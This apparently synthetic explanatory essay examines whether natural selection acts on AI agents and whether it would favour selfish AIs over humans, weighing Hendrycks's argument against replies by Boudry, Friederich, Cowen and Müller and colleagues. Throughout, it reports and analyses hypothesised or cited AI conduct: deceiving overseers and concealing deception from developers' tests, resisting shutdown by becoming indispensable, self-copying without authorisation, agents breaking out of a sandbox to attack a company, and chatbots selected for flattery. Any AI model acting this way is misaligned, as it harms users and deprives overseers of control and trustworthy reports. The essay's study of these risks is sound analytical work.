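# Evolution and competition among AI agents, and what they imply for the role of humans

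## What natural selection requires, and how AI systems might meet the conditions

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but the reasoning does not depend on cells or genes, and he extended it to languages. It may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), since developers copy AI systems, alter the copies, and keep or drop them according to how well they perform. Many newer systems are agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some biologists, philosophers and AI researchers conclude that competition among these agents, and among the firms and states that use them, will push humans aside. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is the best-known version of this argument. Others answer that people breed AI much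 as they breed dogs, and that selection under human control need not produce selfish systems. Both sides use the same few concepts from evolutionary theory, and much of their disagreement is about how strictly to interpret them.

On 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He proposed that machines evolve through selection for their usefulness to people, as animals and plants evolve through natural selection. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He supposed that machines would treat us kindly because they depend on us to fuel them, repair them and build new ones, but he saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. The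 letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

### Lewontin's conditions

The usual short statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ in their traits, individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. The last of these asks too much. As the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out, it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, then the next generation will be taller, even if tall and short reproduce equally from then on. Lewontin's later wording repairs this. With the link between trait and reproduction made explicit, the conditions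 are:

- **Variation:** members of a population differ in some trait.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated members.
- **Differences in fitness:** individuals leave different numbers of offspring, and the differences depend on the trait.

An experiment that Lewontin describes shows how little else the process needs. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chain molecule that can serve as a template for its own copying, into a solution of building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying mistakes produced variants. One of them resisted a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis: with the chemical present it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 minutes for the original type. Suppose that a tube starts with 999 original molecules and a single resistant one, and that the building blocks stay plentiful. The doubling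 times then give these numbers:

| Minutes | Original type | Resistant type | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 41 | 1.02 million | 1.48 million | 59% |
| 82 | 1.05 billion | 2.20 trillion | 99.95% |

No molecule in the tube intends anything, and by most definitions nothing in it is alive. But selection there depends on each of the conditions. Without the chemical, both types doubled every 1.0 minute, so the resistant type would have stayed at one in a thousand. If every new molecule had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being resistant, whatever its template, the faster copying of the resistant ones would produce mostly ordinary RNA. And if the tube held only one type, there would be nothing to select between. Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin notes that it occurs between two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, provided that one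 divides faster.

Godfrey-Smith adds two points that matter for AI. First, variation need not be random. Selection can act on changes that someone designed as improvements, although it then explains less of the result because the design explains part of it. Second, deaths alone are not enough for evolution by natural selection. If a disease kills more of one type than another and nobody reproduces, the mix of types changes, but this is at most one part of the process.

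### What could evolve

Anyone asking whether AI evolves first has to say what the population consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with their environment as cohesive wholes, with the result that some replicators are copied more than others. For example, a gene is a replicator and a hen is an interactor. In AI, the replicators would be files and texts, and the interactors would be running agents or the firms that deploy them.

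A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. The file that holds them is easy to copy exactly. Because such copying introduces no variation, the artificial-life researcher Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model which reproduces only by copying its file can replicate but cannot evolve. This is right for one model and its copies, but selection can still act on a population of different models. If users copy one of them ten times as often as the rest, its share rises, as the resistant RNA's did, and change stops only when the supply of different models runs out. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich similarly treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of selection, because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutations.

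Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains existing weights further on new data, supplies the missing variants. The resulting model resembles its parent much more than it resembles an unrelated model, differs from its siblings, and can become a parent in turn. Fine-tunes of openly published models therefore meet all the conditions if some of them attract more copies and descendants than others because of how they behave. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, is a second route. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists it with deployment as a way model lineages replicate.

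In all of this, people do the copying. Hintze considered but did not test a version in which a model would copy its own weights and fine-tune the copy on text that it inherits and alters. Hintze did demonstrate heredity in very small models through a "genome", a program text that trains each offspring to write the same text again. In one lineage, a copying error changed "ever" to "evs." in a part of the text that has no function, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring carried the error.

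Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, are as easy to copy as any other text, and users edit what they pass on. Engineers have automated this process with evolutionary prompt search, in which a program writes variants of a prompt, scores them on a task and builds the next round from the best. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry count such searches among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose parts, learning rules or deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The conditions for natural selection clearly hold in a prompt search, but they hold less neatly among prompts that people share, because a user may combine pieces from many sources and leave no clear parent.

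Perhaps the clearest current case of evolution in AI systems is the agent template, which is the code, instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. The underlying model's weights can stay the same throughout. Anyone who examined only the model would miss this evolution, which is why Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessments to examine the surrounding agentic system.

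Such agents do not vary blindly, and Lo and Zhao distinguish three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed and only selection changes the population. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, keep the best, and decide how extensively to search. By Godfrey-Smith's standard, none of this rules out natural selection, as long as variants still leave different numbers of descendants.

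Model families, such as OpenAI's GPT series, fit the conditions less well. A company usually replaces one version with the next, and the new one may inherit data, architecture and training methods without inheriting any weights. Hendrycks counts this as sufficient heredity. He argues that successive versions need only be similar, with no reproduction in the usual sense, and he appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. The equation covers this case, but it divides the change into two parts: selection, where some variants leave more descendants than others, and change that arises because descendants differ from their ancestors. A single line of successors has only the second part, as does a car maker's series of yearly models. Selection occurs when several families compete and the successful ones get more money and more imitators. Boudry and Friederich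 object that even then, developers borrow improvements from one another so freely that the lines of descent mix and selection weakens.

Firms fit the conditions even more loosely. They bring models to market and succeed or fail as wholes, which makes them good interactors. But successful firms mostly grow and rarely produce anything like offspring, and bankruptcy only removes firms. Boudry and Friederich similarly treat empires and human societies as marginal cases because they grow at different rates without clearly defined events of reproduction. Rivals copy business practices, which gives those practices a sort of heredity, so they may be better candidates than firms.

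Some researchers doubt that AI meets the conditions at all. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) holds that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", since many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate it. This fairly describes one model on one server, but it leaves out the people who alter models and republish them. Copying alone, however, is not evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers, and they say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

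### Fitness, selfishness and breeding

Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves, not a measure of its quality or its value to anyone. Hendrycks uses the word this way for AI, as the degree to which a system propagates, and observes that a product that only appears useful may also be adopted. Using the expected number excludes luck, so a mediocre prompt does not become fit because someone famous posted it. Timing also matters. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members each split into exactly two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Their members leave the same number of offspring, but after ten days the first type has multiplied 1,024-fold and the second 32-fold. Software can take minutes to copy, so a count that ignores time could be badly misleading.

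In biology, a trait is selfish when it increases its bearer's replication at the expense of others, whether or not the bearer intends it. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that gets into grazing animals by infecting an ant and making it climb a blade of grass. On his reading, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in the same sense, even if nobody involved means any harm. But the word can mislead when it moves between genes and the animals that carry them. Boudry and Friederich grant that one may speak of "selfish replicators" even in domesticated animals, but in a harmless sense. The genes that make dogs tame, for example, have copied themselves very successfully.

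Breeding and blind selection differ in who controls the copying and who sets the criteria for success. Müller and colleagues call it a breeder scenario when humans do both, and an ecosystem scenario when selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Other writers call the first scenario "domestication" and the shift to the second "going feral". An essay at Human Progress judges domestication by human control over reproduction, and by that test house cats are only partly domesticated. Lewontin's conditions hold in both scenarios, so they can't be used to tell them apart. Godfrey-Smith notes that biological theory draws no important line between natural and artificial selection. In the test-tube experiment, for example, an experimenter chose the chemical that the RNA was exposed to. Control can also be divided. A company may decide which of its models to copy while its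 customers, in effect, decide which ones are worth copying. How well either scenario describes present-day AI is disputed.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

When people say that AI will marginalise humans, they may mean that humans will lose their economic role, lose control over institutions such as governments and firms, or die out. Warnings often shift between these meanings. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry said that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans", which are two very different outcomes.

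People can lose either work or self-government and keep the other. Pensioners have mostly left the labour market and still vote. Butler's letter describes nearly the reverse, with more and more people working as attendants to machines while the machines hold the real supremacy. In his account, the human species survives and even improves. Extinction would end both work and self-government, but it need not result from the loss of either, since a sufficiently bad catastrophe could strike a fully employed democracy.

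Each outcome therefore needs its own argument. Evidence that AI can do a job more cheaply than a person bears on wages and employment. Whether people then lose influence depends on how far institutions still need their work and consent. Writers call the step-by-step loss of that influence gradual disempowerment. Human survival also depends on, among other things, whether AI systems could maintain and reproduce themselves without people and whether their spread would do physical harm. Lo and Zhao keep such questions separate in their model of coevolution, in which selection can favour AI that still benefits humans, but too little to prevent their numbers from falling. But if AI lineages cannot recover from failures without human help, the human decline weakens AI as well, and under the model's assumptions AI cannot drive the human population to zero.

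## The argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans

Much of this argument was in print by the early 1990s. Farmer and Belin predicted in their essay *Artificial Life* (1990) that organisms designed by people but able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years. At first, people would rewrite the organisms' "genomes" for commercial purposes, to the benefit of both species. Later, the organisms would control their own genomes. Change would then be very fast, because a designer can pass on an improvement directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance. Farmer and Belin expected "economic and political pressures" to make these organisms at least as capable as humans, which "may engender competition with humans".

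They did not claim to know whether our successors would be "cold and malevolent" or far wiser than us, and the essay treats the replacement of one species by another as the ordinary course of evolution. Hendrycks also finds this attitude among some leading AI scientists, and he rejects it because it confuses evolution with progress. He also gives a reason to expect the worse outcome.

### The steps and the hedges

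His lecture slides make the strongest version of the claim, that advanced AIs "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate the selection of the most influential AIs". But the premise is only that natural selection "May be a Dominant Force in AI Development". The 2023 paper is similarly hedged, and describes its own account of how humans lose control as speculative and far from certain. An uncertain premise can't support a definite conclusion, so the argument is best read as a claim about a serious possibility.

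Hendrycks works from two premises, but it helps to split them further:

1. Firms and armed forces compete, and this competition settles which AI systems spread.
2. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to act against human interests.

Some of these steps require AIs to be selfish. Others require only that they be cheaper than people.

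### Competition and delegation

To illustrate the first step, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without trouble, the company finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. Eventually it gives its AIs access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist the trend lose out, as a clothing maker would if it insisted on using hand looms.

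The AI in this story doesn't have to be selfish. An obedient and reliable AI would have the same effect, and the more reliable it was, the sooner people would stop checking its work. Power looms displaced weavers without any deception. If the worry is that people will lose their jobs, or that managers will stop making decisions, the first step of the argument is nearly enough by itself, provided that AI becomes good and cheap enough.

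The military case works similarly. Suppose a government expects certain defeat if it keeps its weapons under close human control, and a 10% chance of losing control of them if it doesn't. It may well accept that risk. But if its enemy reasons the same way, neither side gains the advantage it took the risk for. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

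Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, was far stronger and much harder to understand. Developers did give up transparency as performance improved, but no program spread because it was opaque. An equally strong system that was easier to inspect would have competed just as well.

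### What passing Lewontin's test establishes

The second step holds for many AI systems, such as fine-tuned models and agent templates. But natural selection also acts on brewer's yeast, so this is little evidence that they are dangerous. Hendrycks accepts that the rest is "a question of degree". He argues that selection is more intense when competition is greater, systems vary more and they adapt faster, and he expects all three to be high. Variation, for example, should persist because armies, companies and individuals want different things from an AI, and groups of different models tend to make better decisions than any one of them.

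Another problem with the phrase "natural selection favours AIs over humans" is that Lewontin's conditions describe variants within one population, and humans and AIs are not variants of one lineage. The argument involves both selection among AIs, which changes what AIs are like, and competition between AIs and humans for work and resources. Hendrycks himself compares this competition to the arrival of an invasive species. It can happen without selection among AIs, since a single unchanging AI model could take over most human work if it were cheap enough.

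A group can also lose such a competition while growing in number. In the test-tube example above, the ordinary RNA shrank to a tiny share of the molecules even as its numbers rose about a millionfold. Humans might similarly become a tiny part of a growing economy without becoming fewer or poorer. But they would be in real trouble if AIs used up something humans need, such as land or energy, or if humans' share of income no longer covered its price.

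### From selection to selfishness

The argument for the third step begins with examples from nature. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so a gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear. Cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise.

Hendrycks then argues that an AI under weaker constraints will usually outperform one under stronger constraints, because it has more options. For example, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law can take an illegal shortcut when nobody is looking, and otherwise behave just like an AI told never to break the law. An AI could also spread by becoming so entangled in a company's daily operations that nobody dares to switch it off.

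The argument that having more options helps an agent holds if its surroundings don't react to it. But customers, courts and trading partners do react, so having fewer options can be an advantage. People lend more readily to a borrower who cannot run away. A bank might pay extra for an AI that demonstrably cannot falsify accounts, because the bank would be liable for the fraud. Whether weaker constraints give an AI an advantage therefore depends on how often misconduct is discovered and who is held responsible for it.

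The argument also depends on a broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks counts as selfish an AI that deceives its overseers until it is powerful enough to ignore them, an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers to be efficient, and an AI that simply automates a job. This definition would also cover the power loom. It is a legitimate way to use the word, but evidence for the mild kind of selfishness is then not evidence for the alarming kind. It is easy to believe that automation will spread, but the claim that deceptive AIs will outcompete honest ones needs separate support, and the examples of lions and cuckoos provide only an analogy.

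### Why cooperation might not extend to humans

Cooperation is also common in nature, and Hendrycks examines whether any of the mechanisms that sustain it would make AIs treat humans well.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they tend to carry the same genes. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, it favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how many offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is how many the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favours helping if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI and a human *r* is about zero, so no gain is large enough. Between two copies of the same model *r* is 1, so they should help each other whenever the gain exceeds the loss. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs favour one another and could turn them against us. But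 zero relatedness predicts only that AIs would be indifferent to humans, and conflict would also require something that both sides want.

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. In the standard model, it can be sustained when the chance of meeting again is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, the chance must be greater than one in four. But if humans became so limited compared with AIs that an AI gained less from their favours than it gave up for its own, the AI would lose by cooperating, however often they met. Hendrycks gives the example of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate because ravens have little to offer us. He expects trade between humans and AIs to fade for the same reason.

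In indirect reciprocity, those who help others gain a reputation that makes them more likely to receive help themselves. Again he thinks that AIs would have little use for human goodwill. This seems hasty, because an AI's treatment of humans might affect how other AIs treat it. That would happen if they saw this treatment as a sign of how the AI behaves towards anyone weaker, but nobody knows whether they would.

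Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. It would protect humans only if mixed groups of humans and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone, and Hendrycks expects that they eventually won't. He adds that cooperation within a group often goes with hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

He also does not rely on more intelligent AIs being more moral. That would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that AIs choose to act on. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might replace people with digital minds that are happier and use less energy.

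Hendrycks thinks enforcement has a better chance of working. Human groups have long banded together against bullies and would-be tyrants, and he hopes that AIs and humans could similarly restrain dangerous AIs. But this works only while no single member is stronger than all the others combined. It also works badly against those who behave well whenever they might be caught. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either.

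Most of these failures depend on the assumption that humans will have little to offer. While AIs still need people for electricity, repairs, customers or legal permission, reciprocity and mixed groups can benefit them. So the argument applies mainly to a later period, and it needs to include how AIs would reach that period from one in which human approval largely determines which of them are copied.

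### Losing what people value without selfish AIs

Two earlier works reach similarly bleak conclusions without assuming that AIs exploit humans. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if minds could be copied and modified like software. In one scenario, people buy specialised mental modules to replace parts of their own thinking because the modules work better, and eventually nobody conscious is left. In another, minds remain conscious but only work. Humour, love, games and art disappear because they take time that a competitor would spend on something productive.

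Bostrom presents these as possibilities, mainly to challenge the assumption that evolution leads to things worth having. He also considers how some of what we value might survive. Humans may have evolved some of their art and humour as displays that use up resources, like a peacock's tail, and such displays can survive if they win partners or allies. But the displays that suit future minds might not be ones we would value. The harm in these scenarios comes from minds devoting less and less to anything that doesn't help them compete, which can happen without anyone lying, stealing or seizing power.

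In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander generalises this to competition of every kind, from arms races to farming. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, is his name for whatever makes competitors sacrifice things they value and end up no better off than their rivals. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms on a lake would each earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out the profits. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches the filter off, that farmer earns $999 and the others earn $699. Switching off gains a farmer $299 a month whatever the others do, but if they all do it, their profits return to zero.

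Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume 100% selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if behaviour were only 95% selfish. Whether it would win in the fish-farm example depends on what the unselfish 5% means. If each farmer counts a dollar lost by someone else as a loss of five cents, then the $999 of harm from switching off a filter counts as about $50, and the farmer still switches it off. The farmer would keep the filter running only if it cost less than about $51 a month. If instead one farmer in twenty is willing to pay to police the lake, the result could be different.

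Kind farmers also have to stay in business. Suppose some farmers would keep their filters on regardless, but the bank forecloses on whichever farms earn least. The kind farmers earn $300 less than their neighbours, so they lose their farms first. People who don't use filters can end up owning all the farms on the lake without anyone becoming more selfish. AI developers who spend more on safety than their rivals could be in the same position, but only if the spending loses them more business than it brings in.

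Alexander lists four things that have so far kept competition from destroying everything else: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and companies often competing by giving people what they want. AI could weaken some of these. For example, employers gain little by working people until they collapse, but this physical limit no longer protects people once machines can do the work.

### Cowen's objection

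In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes. The reply is also mainly about whether competition gives people what they want. Cowen complains that the paper has no model, although evolutionary biology and economics both have many. He finds this hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's public estimate of a more than 80% chance of doom. He also dismisses some of the paper's anecdotes, including a story about people in colonial Delhi breeding cobras to collect a bounty, which he thinks is probably false.

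Cowen wants any model to include two simple ideas. The first is that, at least in the early days, humans will reproduce the AIs that please them, as users did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthless employees, so it isn't obvious why they would look for ruthless AIs. The second is that humans can use the kinds of contracts economists study, between a principal who wants something done and an agent who does it.

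The first idea is a serious problem for the inference that selection will make AIs selfish, because it means that an AI's fitness depends largely on pleasing people. Hendrycks's partial answer is that an AI that flatters its users, or hides its mistakes from them, may please them more than one that serves them well. An AI may also please the people who choose it while harming others. For example, a company may be delighted with an AI that quietly breaks the law, but the people harmed had no say in whether to copy it. Cowen's point is strongest where the person choosing the AI also bears the consequences.

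Cowen notes that the second idea works best if the agent is neutral about risk. The principal can then, in effect, sell the project to the agent for a fixed fee. The agent keeps any profit and bears any loss, so it has a strong incentive to do the job well. But this assumes that the agent can cover a loss. An AI that owns nothing cannot, and switching it off is a penalty only if it acts to avoid being switched off. Cowen partly anticipates this problem. He says that if AIs shirk altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would mean that humans were again doing the selecting.

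Cowen's complaint that nobody had modelled the process was fair when he made it, but researchers have since built models of the kind he asked for, including the coevolution model by Lo and Zhao.

### What the conclusion depends on

The argument depends first on who controls copying. If developers can refuse to copy a dangerous AI, and their refusal holds, selection need not produce selfish behaviour. People who compare AI to dogs argue roughly this. Hendrycks replies that developers have less choice than they appear to, because a company that must match its rivals will copy whatever sells, so competition shapes what humans select. His reply is plausible where rivals can easily sell what one company withholds, but much less so where a few firms or a regulator can keep a product off the market.

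The second is how strong selection is compared with design. Suppose that deceptive AIs leave 10% more copies than honest ones in each generation, and that developers find and correct some fraction of the deceptive ones before the next generation. If developers correct 5%, deception spreads until it levels off at about 45% of the population. If they correct more than about 9%, it dies out. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out honest AIs that become deceptive, but they show that the presence of selection alone doesn't determine whether deception persists. Concealment also matters, because an AI that hides its deception well lowers the fraction that developers can correct, and a small advantage in copying might then be enough for deception to spread.

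The third is whether helping humans helps AIs spread, and which humans they have to help. As long as AIs spread because people choose them, being helpful is an advantage, at least where people can tell real help from a convincing imitation. That advantage disappears if AIs can get electricity, hardware and repairs without anyone's approval. Even before then, the people who choose an AI may not be the people it affects. An AI that serves a factory owner by replacing the workers is helping a human, and it will spread for that reason.

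## Are AI systems bred or do they evolve blindly?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they reject what Hendrycks infers from this. To show that AI evolves, they argue, he uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, but the selfishness he then predicts is typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They agree with him that selection can occur either way, but they think whether someone is choosing matters a great deal for what selection produces.

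### Darwinian spaces

They start from a framework in Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. If we treat each respect as a dimension, every evolving population has a place in a "Darwinian space", with the textbook cases in one corner. Boudry and Friederich discuss these dimensions:

| Dimension | Typically Darwinian | Less Darwinian |
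|---|---|---|
| Copying | Faithful, with occasional errors | Perfect, or too sloppy to preserve traits |
| Variation | Plentiful, mostly small changes | Scarce, or large redesigns |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth: similar variants do about equally well | Rugged: a small change can ruin a variant |
| Reproduction | Specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm | No such specialisation |
| Success | Depends on the variant's own traits | Depends on luck or circumstances |
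| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and unrelated older lines |
| Direction | Nobody guides variation or selection | Intelligent agents guide one or both |

AI development is far from textbook Darwinian evolution in the last two rows, and often in the second row too, because engineers sometimes replace a whole design instead of adjusting it. But less Darwinian evolution isn't necessarily slower or safer. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes from very different bacteria without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to an AI that finds and incorporates the code it needs to survive.

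For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is direction. People can direct which variants arise, which reproduce, or both, and choosing which reproduce has the larger effect. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations, so the variation is blind, but they then keep only the plants they like. Breeders can also keep a trait that would be ruinous in the wild. An animal that gives up its food on command would soon starve in a forest, but a kennel owner may choose to breed it.

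### What the comparison with dogs supports

People bred many kinds of dogs for meekness and obedience, and they killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This process involved variation, heredity and differences in fitness, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position for now, since developers decide which systems to build, release and abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. If developers weed out systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry, those traits lower a system's fitness.

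However, domesticated AI can still be dangerous. As Boudry and Friederich themselves acknowledge, some people bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI to kill. Dog breeding shows that selection need not produce selfishness, but whether developers will breed AI for gentleness depends on what is profitable.

Hendrycks expects competition to make gentleness unprofitable. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed security failures, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But regulators and courts helped make flying safer, and a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while an AI may harm people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which gives it more ways to fail, and that engineers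 understand it less well.

Their reassurance applies only while humans control how AI systems are copied. They expect that systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for many generations might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. They call this a grave danger to human societies and accept that an accident or a rogue actor could cause it. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, which would not be blind either. That isn't much comfort, because such systems would plan it for their own purposes, which need not include our welfare.

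### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, answered in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They too distinguish human-controlled breeding from an open ecosystem, but they doubt that breeding AI would keep people in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control of their reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and a cleverer AI can better deceive people and escape their control.

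In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. For decades, developers have selected them for greater ability. They now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He later condensed this essay into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller and colleagues replied to it in July 2026.

The chess programs show that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. They are less informative about whether ability weakens control, because a chess program can only choose moves. Being able to write software and persuade people would help an agent get around its overseers. A reader's comment on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* gives the example of agents running on OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. Müller and colleagues have the better argument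 about agents like these.

But they understate what breeders can do. Dog breeders selected for obedience, which directly affects control, and AI developers can also select for obedience and ability together. One could test whether this works by measuring how often successive generations of agents exceed their permissions. If the rate keeps falling as ability rises, Boudry is right.

Müller and colleagues also argue that superior intelligence would not protect humans from evolving AI, which could be dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. They point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals even though it has no brain. This is a good example, but nobody bred rabies to be harmless, and humans don't control the reproduction of viruses as they do that of cows. Rabies therefore illustrates the danger of AI whose reproduction humans no longer control.

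### Many breeders

Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who object that the comparison with breeding assumes central control. A developer may select for docility, but once it publishes a model's weights, a platform may select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack computers. Müller and colleagues think this kind of selection is closer to ecology than to farming.

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. He adds that people who want different things will shape AI in different ways, which makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. Someone might breed an AI to be addictive, but the harm would come from a human wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

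He is right that this isn't blind selection. But the variety of breeders gives less protection than he suggests, because people who differ in most of their wishes may still share one. Suppose a thousand users each want something different from their agents, but nearly all of them prefer an agent that finishes a job without stopping to ask for permission. Agents that don't ask will then spread in every line. Darwin called this unconscious selection, in which people keep the specimens they like and change the breed without intending to. One could test for it by tracing the descendants of open models and checking whether the most copied ones share traits that no user asked for.

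### Selection for pleasing people

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives another reason to expect docile AI. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so natural selection gave them a drive to find food and avoid danger. An AI doesn't have to find its own electricity, and users choose it for being useful to them. Heylighen concludes that selection makes AI the opposite of dominant and, if anything, sycophantic.

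A chatbot that pleases its users can also harm them. Heylighen himself warns that chatbots reinforce users' unrealistic beliefs, and says that some people have become paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their thinking. Individual cases can't show how common such harm is, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But selection could plausibly favour chatbots that encourage such thinking, because they please users.

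Suppose a developer compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that users prefer. In 90 of every 100 conversations, both versions give the same answer. In the other ten, the user is mistaken, and the candid version points this out while the flattering version agrees. If users prefer the flattering answer in seven of those ten conversations, the developer keeps the flattering version. That version then confirms a user's mistake in one conversation out of ten, and for a few users the mistake is a delusion. Although the developer controlled all the copying, it selected a flattering chatbot without ever wanting one.

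*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives a more general version. In one of its models, an AI's fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators, and evolution increases both. Objective tests could remove the selection for deceiving people, although AIs might still find ways to score well without doing the task properly. Such tests exist for computer code, but testing whether a conversation did someone good is much harder. Heylighen's claim that AI becomes submissive is plausible, but submissive AI is safe only if what users reward is also good for them. A developer could check this by comparing users' ratings with how those users are doing months later.

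### Where deception comes from

Müller and colleagues point out that language models can already deceive. Boudry thinks this comes mainly from their training text. People lie and write about lying, so a model will produce lies where the context calls for them, just as it will produce declarations of love for a character in a romance novel. For deception to have evolved, deceptive agents would have had to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on the trait. He thinks deception lowers a model's fitness, because developers retrain models that they catch deceiving.

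Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. They are right about the danger, since a false entry in a company's accounts does the same damage either way. Boudry is right that today's deception is not evidence that natural selection has made AI selfish. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to such evidence. In its experiment, deception consistently arose as language-model agents improved their behaviour through repeated competition. But the researchers designed the competition, so we can't infer from it whether deceptive systems are copied more often in the market.

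In his later essay, Boudry goes further and claims that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his point about retraining, since deception that developers don't find survives retraining. Researchers could look for such deception by measuring it with tests that the developers did not use to choose between models. If deception falls only on the developers' own tests, the developers are probably selecting for better concealment.

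Boudry finds support in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay by Eric Drexler (2025), an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler argues that our intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved biologically, and that AI is different. In passages Boudry quotes, Drexler says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. A single AI system may also consist of dozens of models that start up for a short task and then disappear, leaving no lasting entity.

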